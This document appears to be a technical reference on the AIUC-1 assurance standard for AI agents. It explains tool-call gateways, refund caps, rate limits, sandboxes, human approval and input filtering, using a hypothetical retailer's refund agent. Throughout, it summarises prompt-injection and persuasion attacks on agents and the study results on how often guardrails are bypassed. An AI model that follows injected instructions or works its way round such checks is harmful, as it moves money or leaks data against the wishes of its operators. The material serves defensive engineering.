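# Technical safeguards for AI agents under the AIUC-1 assurance standard, with or without a governance programme

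## The assurance standard and the governance programme

AIUC-1 is a private standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US firm that certifies, audits and insures such agents, launched it in July 2025. An AIUC-1 auditor examines one named system, checking what data it can reach, what limits its actions and what goes into its logs. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that auditors often offer alongside AIUC-1, covers how a whole organisation manages AI. It applies to the organisation's policies, roles, risk assessments, audits and reviews, which together make up a governance programme. An organisation does not need a governance programme to guard an agent well, and even an elaborate programme does not guarantee that its agents are well guarded.

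### Agents, tool calls and safeguards

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with some autonomy. A chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy only produces text, but it becomes an agent if the shop connects it to the payment system and lets it decide when to refund a customer.

The connection works through tool calls, which are requests by an agent to run a function in another system. The model produces the name of the function ("issue refund") and its values, such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an agent typically goes through hundreds of these decision cycles before a person sees the output, if anyone does.

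An agentic system is the whole deployment, made up of one or more agents together with their models, prompts, data, tools, permissions and human oversight. Two shops may use the same model, but if one caps refunds at $50 and the other has no cap, their risks differ greatly. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) on 22 July 2026, concludes that assessing only the model cannot establish that a deployment is properly controlled.

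A technical safeguard is a mechanism in the running system that prevents, limits, detects or stops unwanted behaviour. Code that holds a large refund until a manager approves it is a technical safeguard, but a staff handbook rule requiring that approval is not. These safeguards have to handle both the agent's own mistakes and prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that is intended to make it follow someone else's instructions. A customer's email or a web page can carry such text, so the danger exists even where every employee behaves well.

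Two further terms recur in AIUC's documents. The operating envelope is the set of tasks, data, tools, actions and limits that an organisation has approved for the system. A material change is a change to the system or its use that could alter its risks or invalidate an earlier test result. Adding a tool or raising a refund limit can matter as much as replacing the model.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

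The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it certifies how an organisation manages AI rather than a particular product. ISO 9001 does the same for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and all three have a similar layout.

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the binding requirements. Clause 4 requires an organisation to determine its context, the parties with an interest in its use of AI, and the scope of the management system. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Most of the AI-specific work comes under clause 6, on planning, where the organisation defines how it will assess and treat AI risks and how it will assess the effects of its systems on individuals and society. Clause 7 covers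 support, including resources, competence, awareness and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out what it planned. Clause 9 requires measurement, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and keep improving the system.

Annex A then lists 38 controls under nine headings.

| Annex A heading | Subject | Controls |
|---|---|---|
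| A.2 | AI policy, its fit with other policies, and its review | 3 |
| A.3 | Roles, and a way to report concerns | 2 |
| A.4 | Documentation of resources: data, tools, computing, people | 5 |
| A.5 | Assessment of impacts on individuals and society | 4 |
| A.6 | The life cycle of an AI system, from objectives to operation | 9 |
| A.7 | Data: acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation | 5 |
| A.8 | Information for users and other interested parties | 4 |
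| A.9 | Responsible use of AI systems | 3 |
| A.10 | Suppliers, customers and the division of responsibilities | 3 |

An organisation need not adopt all 38 controls. It compares the ones it has chosen with the list and writes a statement of applicability, in which it justifies including or leaving out each control.

The standard also covers running systems. An organisation that adopts control A.6.2.6 must define and document what the ongoing operation of an AI system needs, including at least system and performance monitoring. One that adopts control A.6.2.8 must decide in which phases of the life cycle to keep event logs, and must keep them at least while the system is in use.

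The company largely decides for itself what to monitor and log. Annex B gives examples of what a log might hold, such as the date and time of each use, but its guidance isn't binding. Neither control requires a company with a refund agent to record the amount in each tool call, or to raise an alert when the agent tries a function outside its remit. A careful company would decide to do both after its own risk assessment, but a less careful one could satisfy the same two controls with a much thinner log, provided that its documents and practice agree. This latitude is reasonable for a standard meant to fit a hospital's image classifier and a bank's credit model as well as an agent, but it means that the certificate alone is weak evidence about the safeguards around any particular agent.

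### Who writes AIUC-1, and who certifies

AIUC launched publicly on 23 July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) names its founders as Rune Kvist, Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani, and lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the investors. The audit firm Schellman (2026) credits a consortium of more than 60 security leaders from large companies with helping to develop the standard, and names the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as development partners. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a longer list of technical contributors, including Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud, Cisco and MongoDB. It is hard to tell from these lists how much each of them wrote. AIUC publishes the standard and controls its revision.

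For AIUC-1 certification, an external auditor checks the controls. AIUC itself attacks and probes the agent in technical tests, which it repeats at intervals. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman became the first authorised auditor on 3 February 2026. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November, after a provisional period and an audit of the customer-service company Cresta that AIUC observed. Sensiba describes the auditor's work as an independent review of production code, configuration and logs.

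Under ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate, and a separate accreditation body vouches for the certification body. For example, ANAB, the US national accreditation board, accredits the certification body Schellman. Under AIUC-1, the same company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, performs the tests, awards the certificate and sells insurance for agents. This combination of roles appears to be a conflict of interest. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* sensibly argues that new certifications begin as claims and gain credibility through repeated scrutiny, and that AIUC-1 is at the start of that process.

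The accounting profession has since given AIUC-1 some credibility. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint offering. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established type of report on a service company's controls. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

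AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the January 2026 version, lists 49 items. The release of 15 July 2026 has 53 numbered requirements, of which 51 are active, because AIUC merged E007 into E004 and E014 into E017 in the first-quarter update but kept the retired numbers in the list. A further release was due on 15 October 2026. A company preparing for an audit should work from AIUC's online registry and changelog, since parts of the July text may be out of date.

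### From requirement to evidence

AIUC-1 has three layers. A requirement is an outcome to be met, a control is a way of meeting it, and evidence is what the auditor looks at to decide whether the control exists and works. For example, D003, on unsafe tool calls, requires that tool calls do not execute unauthorised actions, access restricted information or make decisions beyond their intended scope.

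AIUC illustrates D003 with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. Control D003.1 covers the validation and authorisation of tool calls, and the evidence for it is the configuration that restricts the agent to approved functions and checks the values it passes. D003.2 covers rate limits and transaction caps, and D003.3 covers the record of tool calls. These controls concern what the company has built, while a separate requirement, D004, has an outside tester try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or decide matters outside its scope. The report then sets out the pass criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The institution that deploys the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable, and AIUC states explicitly that neither the assessor nor the tool's provider can make that decision for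 it.

A fourth control, D003.4, requires a person to approve sensitive operations before they run. It is supplemental, so an organisation can meet the requirement without it. A refund agent can therefore be certified even if no person approves its large refunds.

The July text can mislead readers used to ISO standards, where "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. AIUC sorts its controls into "shoulds" and "mays", and the "shoulds" appear to be the core ones. Every control that AIUC's submission calls supplemental corresponds to a "may". A control's category can't be inferred from its number, since E015.2 is a "may" and E015.3 is a "should". The binding designations are in the online registry.

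Whole requirements can also be optional. AIUC's submission describes five as optional or as applying when selected: C007 (flagging high-risk outputs for human review), C008 (monitoring across risk categories), C009 (letting users intervene in real time), E013 (a quality management system) and E017 (transparency documents). Others may not apply to a given system, because AIUC sets the scope of each audit according to the system's capabilities, architecture and context. For example, an agent that never writes code presumably has little evidence to present under B010, which covers generated code.

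These designations affect what a certified system's logs must contain. AIUC urged the Financial Stability Board to rely on execution records, meaning logs of what an agent received, which tools it called with what parameters, who approved, and what resulted. Yet under E015 of AIUC-1, capturing the full execution chain is optional (a "may"). E015's core controls cover inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, with proper storage. D003 narrows the gap because its core controls include tracking all tool calls, but a certified system's logs can still omit approvals and hand-offs between agents. A buyer who needs those records would have to ask which supplemental controls the vendor adopted.

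### The requirements of July 2026

AIUC groups its requirements by subject: data and privacy (A), security (B), safety (C), reliability (D), accountability (E) and society (F). This reference sorts them below by the kind of work each involves, which is more useful to someone who has safeguards but no governance programme. The sorting is based on the release of 15 July 2026, and an asterisk marks the five optional requirements.

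| Kind of work | Subject | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly technical safeguards (26) | Data and privacy | A003 limit agent data access; A004 protect intellectual property and trade secrets; A005 prevent exposure of data between customers; A006 prevent leaks of personal data; A007 prevent violations of others' intellectual property; A008 prevent leaks of credentials and secrets |
| | Security | B002 detect adversarial input; B004 prevent mass automated querying (scraping); B005 filter inputs in real time; B006 prevent unauthorised agent actions; B007 enforce user access privileges; B008 protect the deployment environment; B009 limit over-exposure in outputs; B010 promote secure generated code |
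| | Safety | C003 prevent harmful outputs; C004 prevent out-of-scope outputs; C005 prevent agent-specific high-risk outputs; C006 prevent security vulnerabilities in outputs; C007* flag high-risk outputs for human review; C008* monitor risk categories; C009* enable real-time feedback and intervention |
| | Reliability | D001 prevent hallucinated (made-up) outputs; D003 restrict unsafe tool calls |
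| | Accountability | E009 monitor third-party access; E015 log system activity; E016 disclose the use of AI |
| Testing (7) | Security | B001 third-party tests of adversarial robustness |
| | Safety | C002 pre-deployment tests; C010, C011 and C012 third-party tests for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs and customer-defined risks |
| | Reliability | D002 third-party tests for hallucinations; D004 third-party tests of tool calls |
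| Mainly policies and documents (16) | Data and privacy | A001 input data policy; A002 output data policy |
| | Security | B003 manage public release of technical details |
| | Safety | C001 define a risk taxonomy |
| | Accountability | E001, E002 and E003 failure plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations; E004 assign accountability; E005 document data storage security; E006 vendor due diligence; E008 review internal processes; E010 acceptable use policy; E011 record processing locations; E012 document regulatory compliance; E013* quality management system; E017* transparency policy |
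| Mainly the model developer's tests (2) | Society | F001 prevent cyber misuse; F002 prevent catastrophic misuse |

Some of these placements are debatable. A004 and A007 count as technical because AIUC words both requirements in terms of safeguards and technical controls. But the only core control under A004 is guidance to users on confidential information, and the only one under A007 is documentation of the legal and other protections that the model's provider offers. The filters are all optional ("may") controls. E010 is outside the technical group and has "policy" in its name, but its core controls include detection tools and alerts to users who break the rules. If we sorted by core controls alone, A004 and A007 would leave the technical group and E010 would join it, so the group would have 25 requirements instead of 26.

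The last group is small because most companies build agents on a model that another company trained, and they cannot test whether it could help with a biological weapon. The core control under F002 is therefore the model developer's own test results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. F001 relies on the same kind of results for offensive cyber capabilities.

Technical safeguards make up about half of the list, so good engineering gives a company a head start but is not enough on its own. Sixteen other requirements, or fourteen without the two optional ones, mainly call for a document with someone's name on it, such as a failure plan with an accountable owner, a record of who approved a change, or a quarterly review of decisions. These requirements amount to a small governance programme that covers only the system under audit. AIUC states in its submission that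 AIUC-1 cannot replace a financial institution's board governance or enterprise risk management. The three optional technical safeguards, C007 to C009, all concern monitoring or human intervention. Without any of the optional requirements, an organisation would face at most 46 requirements, including 23 technical safeguards.

### Certification and assurance

AIUC's submission distinguishes certification from deployment-specific assurance, though people use the two terms loosely and AIUC itself adds to the confusion by describing AIUC-1 as an "assurance standard" that ends in a "certificate". Certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria. Deployment-specific assurance is an assessment of the controls for a defined use, in the configuration actually deployed. A competent and independent function assesses whether those controls are suitably designed and, where relevant,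 operating effectively within the approved operating envelope. According to AIUC, neither guarantees safety or moves accountability away from the organisation that uses the system.

By these definitions an AIUC-1 certificate is a certification, though it rests on more evidence about the running system than a management system certificate does. The two kinds of certificate also differ in scope. KPMG, which is also certified to ISO/IEC 42001, announced in August 2026 that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to achieve AIUC-1 certification (KPMG, 2026). Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the firm manages AI, while its AIUC-1 certificate covers aIQ Capture, one platform that KPMG developed. The AIUC-1 certificate does not cover KPMG's other agents, which benefit at most from some shared engineering.

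The same limit applies to customers. Suppose a bank buys a certified agent and connects it to a payment tool that was not part of the audited system. The agent still conforms to AIUC-1 in the configuration the auditor examined, but the bank is running a different one. AIUC proposed that the Financial Stability Board tell institutions that providers' certificates in general can inform a buyer's checks but do not by themselves show that the buyer has configured and controlled its own deployment properly.

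## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

An engineer has to know what an agentic system consists of before limiting it. For example, a hypothetical retailer's support agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and has typical tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. Each tool brings a different danger, because order lookups can expose personal data, refunds move money, and email reaches people outside the company.

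### Scope, operating envelope and risks

The system's boundary must include its less obvious parts. AIUC's list for financial institutions covers the agent's memory, the sources it retrieves text from, its accounts and credentials, any agents it can delegate to, and outside suppliers. An engineer can draw the boundary by starting at the model and following every connection outwards to find what text comes in, which functions the model can call, which account each function runs under, and what that account can do in the system behind it. The accounts are easy to overlook. The retailer may have given its agent a single refund function, but if that function logs in to the payment system with an account that can also change customers' bank details, a fault in the function could change those details too.

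The retailer can then write the operating envelope. AIUC's full definition also covers users, counterparties, monitoring conditions and escalation rules, but a first version fits on a page.

| Part of the envelope | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Answer questions about orders, refund within the returns policy, write to the customer |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, email |
| Data | Orders and contact details of the customer in the conversation, without card numbers |
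| Identity | One service account that belongs to the agent and to no employee |
| Limits | $100 a refund and 20 refunds an hour across all conversations; refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid |
| Approval | A member of staff approves any refund above $100 |
| Excluded | Gift cards, changes of address, refunds to a new payment method, running code |

Twenty refunds an hour is 480 a day, or about one for every 21 conversations. A real retailer would base the hourly figure on its own refund history, including the first week of January.

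Requirement C001 calls for a risk taxonomy, a graded list of what could go wrong with this system. The requirement's core controls cover risk categories with severity levels and examples, alignment with outside frameworks, consistent grading, and documented updates. Most of the categories follow from the envelope. For each tool, the retailer works out what happens if the agent misuses it by mistake, and what happens if someone talks the agent into misusing it.

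*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) provides a starting list of failures to check for in customer service. It includes refunding more than the customer paid, opening an account based on a name alone, giving in to emotional appeals or false claims of authority, and cancelling or changing something without the customer's request. The paper also lists behaviour that a reviewer should not count as a failure, such as giving customers their own booking details or refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids. These exclusions are worth copying because a review without them will produce many false alarms.

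An agent's mistake can be severe even if it involves no money. Refunding $60 to the wrong person is a small loss. Emailing a customer's home address to a stranger loses the retailer no money immediately, but it could put someone in danger. The retailer should therefore rate that mistake as more severe and restrict email at least as tightly as refunds.

### One refund, from the model to the payment system

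A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model looks up the order and proposes a refund call, with a reason attached. Before any money moves, the call goes to software between the model and the retailer's systems, usually called a gateway, which controls whether the call runs.

*Secure agent tool usage*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, recommends authorising every call against a written policy in this way, and passing along the identities of the agent and the user behind the request. In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from four other countries issued similar joint guidance, which calls for a central decision point for every agent action, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*.

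**Identity and credentials.** The gateway has to identify who is calling, so the agent needs its own account. If it uses an employee's login, it can do everything the employee can, and nobody can tell their actions apart in the records. The NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 calls for each agent to have a unique identity, separate from human users, with short-lived credentials. AIUC likewise told the Financial Stability Board that every agent should have a unique, attributable identity. In AIUC-1, however, agent identity is a supplemental control under A003, whose core control limits the data an agent can reach, so a buyer can't assume that a certified agent has its own identity.

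Credentials are the keys and tokens that software presents in place of a password, and they should stay out of the model's input. A008 has a core control on storing them securely, and its examples include fetching a credential only at the moment of the tool call. A model can't leak a payment key in an email if the key was never in its input. B008 covers the connections, and its core controls are authenticating callers and encrypting data in transit. For the retailer, this should mean that the payment system accepts the agent's refund calls only through the gateway, because calls by any other route would bypass the gateway's other checks.

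**Customers' data.** The gateway next checks that the order belongs to the person in the conversation. AIUC words A005 mainly for vendors that serve several companies, with examples such as separate encryption for each client, but the retailer needs the same separation between shoppers. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test environment for building complete customer-service agents, includes a retail agent whose tool code checks ownership right next to the call to the shop's system. A comment in the code explains that an order number is not an identity credential. Anyone can read one off a discarded parcel. The retailer's gateway should therefore take the customer's identity from the login session and ignore any identity the model supplies.

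**Approved services.** B006 restricts the agent to approved services and tool servers. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to a model, and adding another server can take only minutes. The retailer's network rules allow connections to the order system, the payment system and the mail service, and block everything else. If text hidden in a customer's attachment leads the model to try to send data to another address, the connection fails.

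**Functions and values.** Under D003.1 the gateway checks that the proposed function is on a list of allowed ones and validates the values. The format is easy to check. The amount must be a positive number in a supported currency, and the reason must come from a fixed list. Business rules take more thought, but there may be fewer than expected. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the 16 tools of a simulated shop with 17 rules in 97 lines of code, plus some shared definitions. Among other things, the rules require that the customer has logged in, owns the order and has confirmed the change, that the agent has read the order's status before changing it, and that a returned order has been delivered.

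*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case from the same simulated shop that shows why such rules matter. A customer returns a $989.70 tablet and asks for the refund to go to a Mastercard, although they paid with a gift card. The agent agrees and the customer confirms. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, so a policy layer intercepts the refund and returns the reason to the model. The customer, order and amount were all genuine, so only a rule about the refund's destination could have caught the error.

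Leaving the model fewer values to fill in is even safer. The retailer's email function has no address field because the gateway inserts the address from the customer's account.

**Limits and approval.** The gateway then applies the limits under D003.2. Because the kettle costs less than $100, it only has to check how many refunds the agent has issued in the past hour. AWS advises setting rate limits at both the gateway and the tool, and notes that the gateway's metrics show runaway loops.

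*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, counts every authorised attempt towards the quota, even if its outcome is unknown. This is the right choice for refunds, because the money may already have gone when the payment system times out, and a counter that ignored the attempt could understate what the agent had paid out.

Because the kettle cost $60, the call goes straight to the payment system, and the gateway records the call and its result. If the kettle had cost $150, the call would have waited for a person to approve it, which is the supplemental control D003.4.

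### Instructions in the prompt and checks outside the model

The retailer should also put these rules in the agent's prompt, since a model with the limit in its prompt is less likely to promise a customer $150 and then have to retract it. But the customer's messages and attachments also shape the model's output, so whether the model follows the retailer's instruction depends on the model and the rest of the conversation. The gateway compares the amount field with 100, and nothing the customer writes can alter that comparison.

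*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 150 tasks in coding, file handling, finance, law and telecoms, of which 100 were malicious. Attacks succeeded in 22% of the malicious tasks with no defence, 17% with the AIRGuard policy in the prompt, and 4% with a guard that enforced the policy outside the model.

The enforced version also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the model completed to 75%, from 86% with no defence or with the policy in its prompt. The trade-off looks worse for a model that is already better at resisting attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, enforcement cut attack success from 7% to 1%, but it also cut completion of legitimate tasks from 90% to 72%. Losing 18 percentage points of legitimate task completion to prevent 6 points of successful attacks makes sense only where a successful attack would do serious damage.

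This drawback probably stems more from AIRGuard's task than from enforcement itself, because AIRGuard has to judge whether an action suits an open-ended job rather than check it against a narrow rule, such as one on refunds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied retail and airline rules to simulated customer-service agents that already had those rules in their prompts. When an agent broke a rule, enforcement improved compliance without lowering task success. Mean running time changed by less than 7% and the mean cost of model use by less than 4%.

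Persistent attackers strengthen the case for checks outside the model. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), repeated attempts will almost certainly get past a guardrail that depends on the model's susceptibility, whereas their success against a sound fixed check stops rising at whatever the policy leaves open. That can still be a lot, because, as *Agenra* points out, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. If the retailer's policy doesn't limit refunds to the original payment method, the gateway will approve a refund to the Mastercard every time.

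### What pre-execution checks achieve

Many companies already log what their agents do. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that recording a tool call after the agent has attempted it is not the same as controlling it. If the agent pays a false claim overnight, the log helps staff find the payment the next morning, but the money has already gone. A misdirected email can't be recovered at all. The retailer still needs the log for investigations and alerts, but it also needs a control that acts before a request reaches the payment system.

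Yuan and colleagues built such a checkpoint, Aegis, as open-source software that works with 14 agent frameworks. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, Aegis pauses the agent and checks the call in three stages. The first extracts all the text from the call's values, including nested values, and flags the call as suspicious if there is too much to extract. The second compares this text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as malicious database commands, access to sensitive files and leaks of personal data. The third checks the call against the company's own policies. Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records each decision in a log that makes later alterations detectable.

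Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test suite. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. All six errors involved database queries with an "or" condition, which the retailer's agent wouldn't write because it only calls three fixed functions. If the same rate did apply, and each conversation led to three tool calls, Aegis would stop 360 legitimate calls a day. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Customers wouldn't notice this, because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

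The perfect score deserves less weight than the latency figures because the researchers chose the 48 attacks themselves from known techniques, and they acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants. Aegis also cannot stop calls that bypass its software. A more basic gap for the retailer is that none of the seven categories concerns business decisions. For example, a call to refund $60 for a kettle that arrived intact contains no suspicious text. The third stage could enforce a refund cap, but the published tests provide little evidence of how well such policies work.

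*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) comes closer to the retailer's problem. Uchibeke's company, APort, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. A policy engine checked each transfer, with a median delay of 53 milliseconds. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the most restrictive policy, none of 879 did, with a $5,000 prize on offer. The latter result is unsurprising, because Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as having zero capabilities and a limit of $0, and a policy that allows nothing will stop every attack. The more useful finding is that contestants repeatedly convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate, and the engine still denied it because of the amount or the recipient.

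*Sapien* (2026) gives better figures for a policy that leaves the agent able to work. It uses 949 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark, and assumes the worst case, in which a hijacked agent makes any sequence of calls the policy permits. A plain list of allowed tools blocks 82.7% to 86.8% of the attacks, depending on the model. Sapien's policies, which also consider what has happened so far in the task, block 93.2% to 95.2%.

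The crude measure provides most of the protection, so a company with little time should start with it. In about four fifths of the attacks that got past Sapien, the harm was in content the agent wrote, such as the body of an email to a permitted recipient. A fixed rule can check the recipient but can't judge the text, so content filters are needed for that.

The speed of authorization checks matters more for agents with longer tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that one session can involve dozens to hundreds of tool calls. At 53 milliseconds each, 200 checks would add about 11 seconds. Engineers may be tempted to skip the check for minor calls or reuse old decisions, but both shortcuts give attackers an opening. The retailer's refunds need only a few calls each, so the delay doesn't justify either shortcut there.

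### Code and sandboxes

The retailer's envelope does not allow the agent to run code. Suppose the retailer later lets the agent write short programs to analyse spreadsheets that business customers attach. The gateway would receive a single call to run a program and could not monitor what the program did once it started.

A sandbox deals with this by running the program in an isolated environment. Under B006, AIUC lists sandboxes with configurable restrictions on files, network and credentials as a supplemental control. For the spreadsheet job, the sandbox should have access to only the one file, with no network connection or credentials, and the retailer should delete the sandbox afterwards.

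A sandbox can't replace the refund checks. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction that attempts a $500 charge through a permitted payment connection. The sandbox lets the charge through because it has no rule about amounts. A policy check would stop the charge, but it wouldn't contain a malicious program that is already running, so an agent that handles money and runs code needs both a sandbox and a policy check.

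### The most a faulty agent can pay out

With a cap and a rate limit in place, the retailer can put a ceiling on its losses from refunds:

maximum loss = refund cap × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If a fault goes unnoticed overnight for 12 hours, an agent limited to $100 a refund and 20 refunds an hour can pay out at most $100 × 20 × 12 = $24,000. If an alert lets someone stop it after 15 minutes, the maximum falls to $100 × 20 × 0.25 = $500. Response time matters most here because it can be reduced the most. Halving the $100 limit would halve the loss but send many more refunds to staff for approval, while stopping the agent within 15 minutes would divide the loss by 48 without burdening honest customers.

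The $500 figure holds if the gateway spaces refunds out to one every three minutes. If the gateway allows any 20 refunds within a rolling hour, all 20 could go out in the first 15 minutes, for a loss of $2,000. If the count resets on the hour, a fault that spans the reset could use two hours' allowance and pay out $4,000. An engineer who relies on the $500 figure should check which kind of limit the gateway has.

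The count must also cover all conversations together. With 10,000 conversations a day, a limit of 20 refunds per conversation would still allow 200,000 refunds a day. The tested version of Uchibeke's engine judged each call separately, so according to the paper, many small transfers could together exceed what the owner would allow. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

Even a correct figure excludes refunds above $100 that a person approved by mistake, the cost of investigating and putting things right, and anything paid by a route that the gateway doesn't cover, such as a second agent with its own allowance. It also leaves out the harm to honest customers, who share the same 20 refunds an hour and will get nothing once false claims have used them up. For the refunds it does cover, the figure is a ceiling, since some of those paid during the 12 hours would have been genuine.

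The largest omission is harm that doesn't pass through the refund function. Besides the value and speed of transactions, AIUC suggests several measures of exposure, including the number and sensitivity of the records an agent can reach, the outside parties it can contact, and the time needed to reverse its mistakes. The retailer's agent handles about 417 conversations an hour on average, so a limit on order lookups would have to be well above that to allow for busy periods, perhaps 1,000 customers an hour. Over 12 hours, that would expose up to 12,000 customers' details. A rate limit therefore protects data less well than it protects money, and the retailer has to rely on the ownership check instead.

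### What human approval adds

A person can approve large refunds, but this takes time. If staff spent two minutes on each of the 480 refunds that the agent can issue in a day, they would need 16 hours. If only one refund in ten required approval, they would need about an hour and a half. Customers also have to wait. Aegis, for example, suspends the agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a decision, and the retailer may have nobody to make one at night. The safe arrangement is to issue no refund unless someone approves it, and to have the agent tell the customer when to expect an answer.

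People also approve requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional approval prompt accepted 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%), while those who were shown the action's consequences accepted 29 of 120 (24.2%). The second group also accepted slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having more information, regardless of its form. The experiment was too small to show that presenting the consequences worked better than the log.

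*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found similar rates. Depending on the group, participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts. The highest rate was among people who had written their own permission policies beforehand. However, they saw only the actions that their policies referred to them, so the result doesn't show whether writing a policy made them less careful.

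Outside the laboratory, some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide.

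*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a retailer's staff approve 99% of an agent's large refunds, that rate is therefore not proof that the agent should have a higher limit.

Given these results, approval is a useful supplement but a poor main defence. If reviewers let through a quarter of bad requests even with good information, approval still removes most of the losses from large false claims. This is consistent with *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, which argues that human review helps only behind a fixed check and that too many requests wear reviewers down. The paper recommends a fixed limit on approval requests so that an attacker cannot keep asking until a tired reviewer agrees.

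*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sets out the main choices in designing approvals, including what triggers a request, how much each approval covers, what the reviewer sees and how they can respond. For the retailer, a reasonable design would send only refunds above $100 to a person, one at a time. The reviewer would see what the customer paid, where the money will go and the customer's earlier refunds. Each approval would apply only to that order and amount, so nobody could reuse it for another refund.

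An agent with a low payment cap and a tight rate limit may be safer without approvals than one with a high cap and an inattentive reviewer. This makes AIUC's decision to make D003.4 supplemental easier to defend, although it would be harder to defend for an agent that can send $50,000.

### Finding excess permissions and outdated tool lists

Someone has to check for permissions that are too broad, because they cause no errors and may go unnoticed until something misuses them. People soon notice when a permission is too narrow, because the agent's calls fail and customers complain.

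The simplest way to find unneeded access is to compare three lists: the tools and permissions in the operating envelope, those in the live configuration, and those the agent has used in the past three months. Suppose a developer at the retailer added a gift-card function for a holiday promotion and forgot to remove it. The function appears in the configuration but not in the envelope, and the agent hasn't called it since December. Either fact is reason enough to ask whether the agent still needs it. The comparison should also cover the accounts behind the tools, or it will miss that the refund function's login can also change bank details.

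AIUC-1 requires only part of this. B007 has a core control for access reviews at least every quarter, but it mainly covers which people can use and configure the system. The D003 control on reviewing the agent's own tool use and removing unused functions is supplemental, as is the B006 control on watching for unauthorised changes to MCP tools after approval. The B006 control matters wherever another company runs the tool server, since that company can change what a tool does without changing its name. The retailer can store a copy of each tool's definition when it approves the tool, and block the tool if the definition later differs.

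The retailer should also try to break the restrictions in a test environment, because comparing lists won't show whether they work. An engineer can use the agent's credentials to request another customer's order, attempt a refund of $101, and call the payment system without going through the gateway. All three attempts should fail.

Such home-made tests can miss failures. The retail agent in *τ^τ-Bench* passed all ten of its builder's checks but failed about two fifths of a larger set of tests, on parts of the shop's policy that the ten checks did not cover. D004 requires a tester from outside the company, who is more likely to try things the builder did not think of.

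## Filtering inputs and outputs

The gateway can block a refund over the $100 limit, but it has no rule for an email that goes to the right customer and contains an insult, an invented returns policy or a stranger's address. Filters inspect text for such problems, then pass it on, edit it, flag it or block it. Unlike a check on a refund amount, a filter sometimes gets the answer wrong, so a company needs to know how often its filters flag or block acceptable text and how often they miss a problem.

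### Where the filters go

An input filter inspects a customer's message before the model reads it. B005 covers input filtering, and its core control is an automated moderation tool in front of the model, with thresholds that depend on the type and severity of the risk. B002 covers detecting and responding to attacks, and its core controls are alerts, a log of suspected attacks, and a quarterly review of whether detection still works. Filtering before the model is only supplemental under B002, so a company can meet that requirement with a tool that analyses messages after the agent has answered them, when the agent may already have issued a refund.

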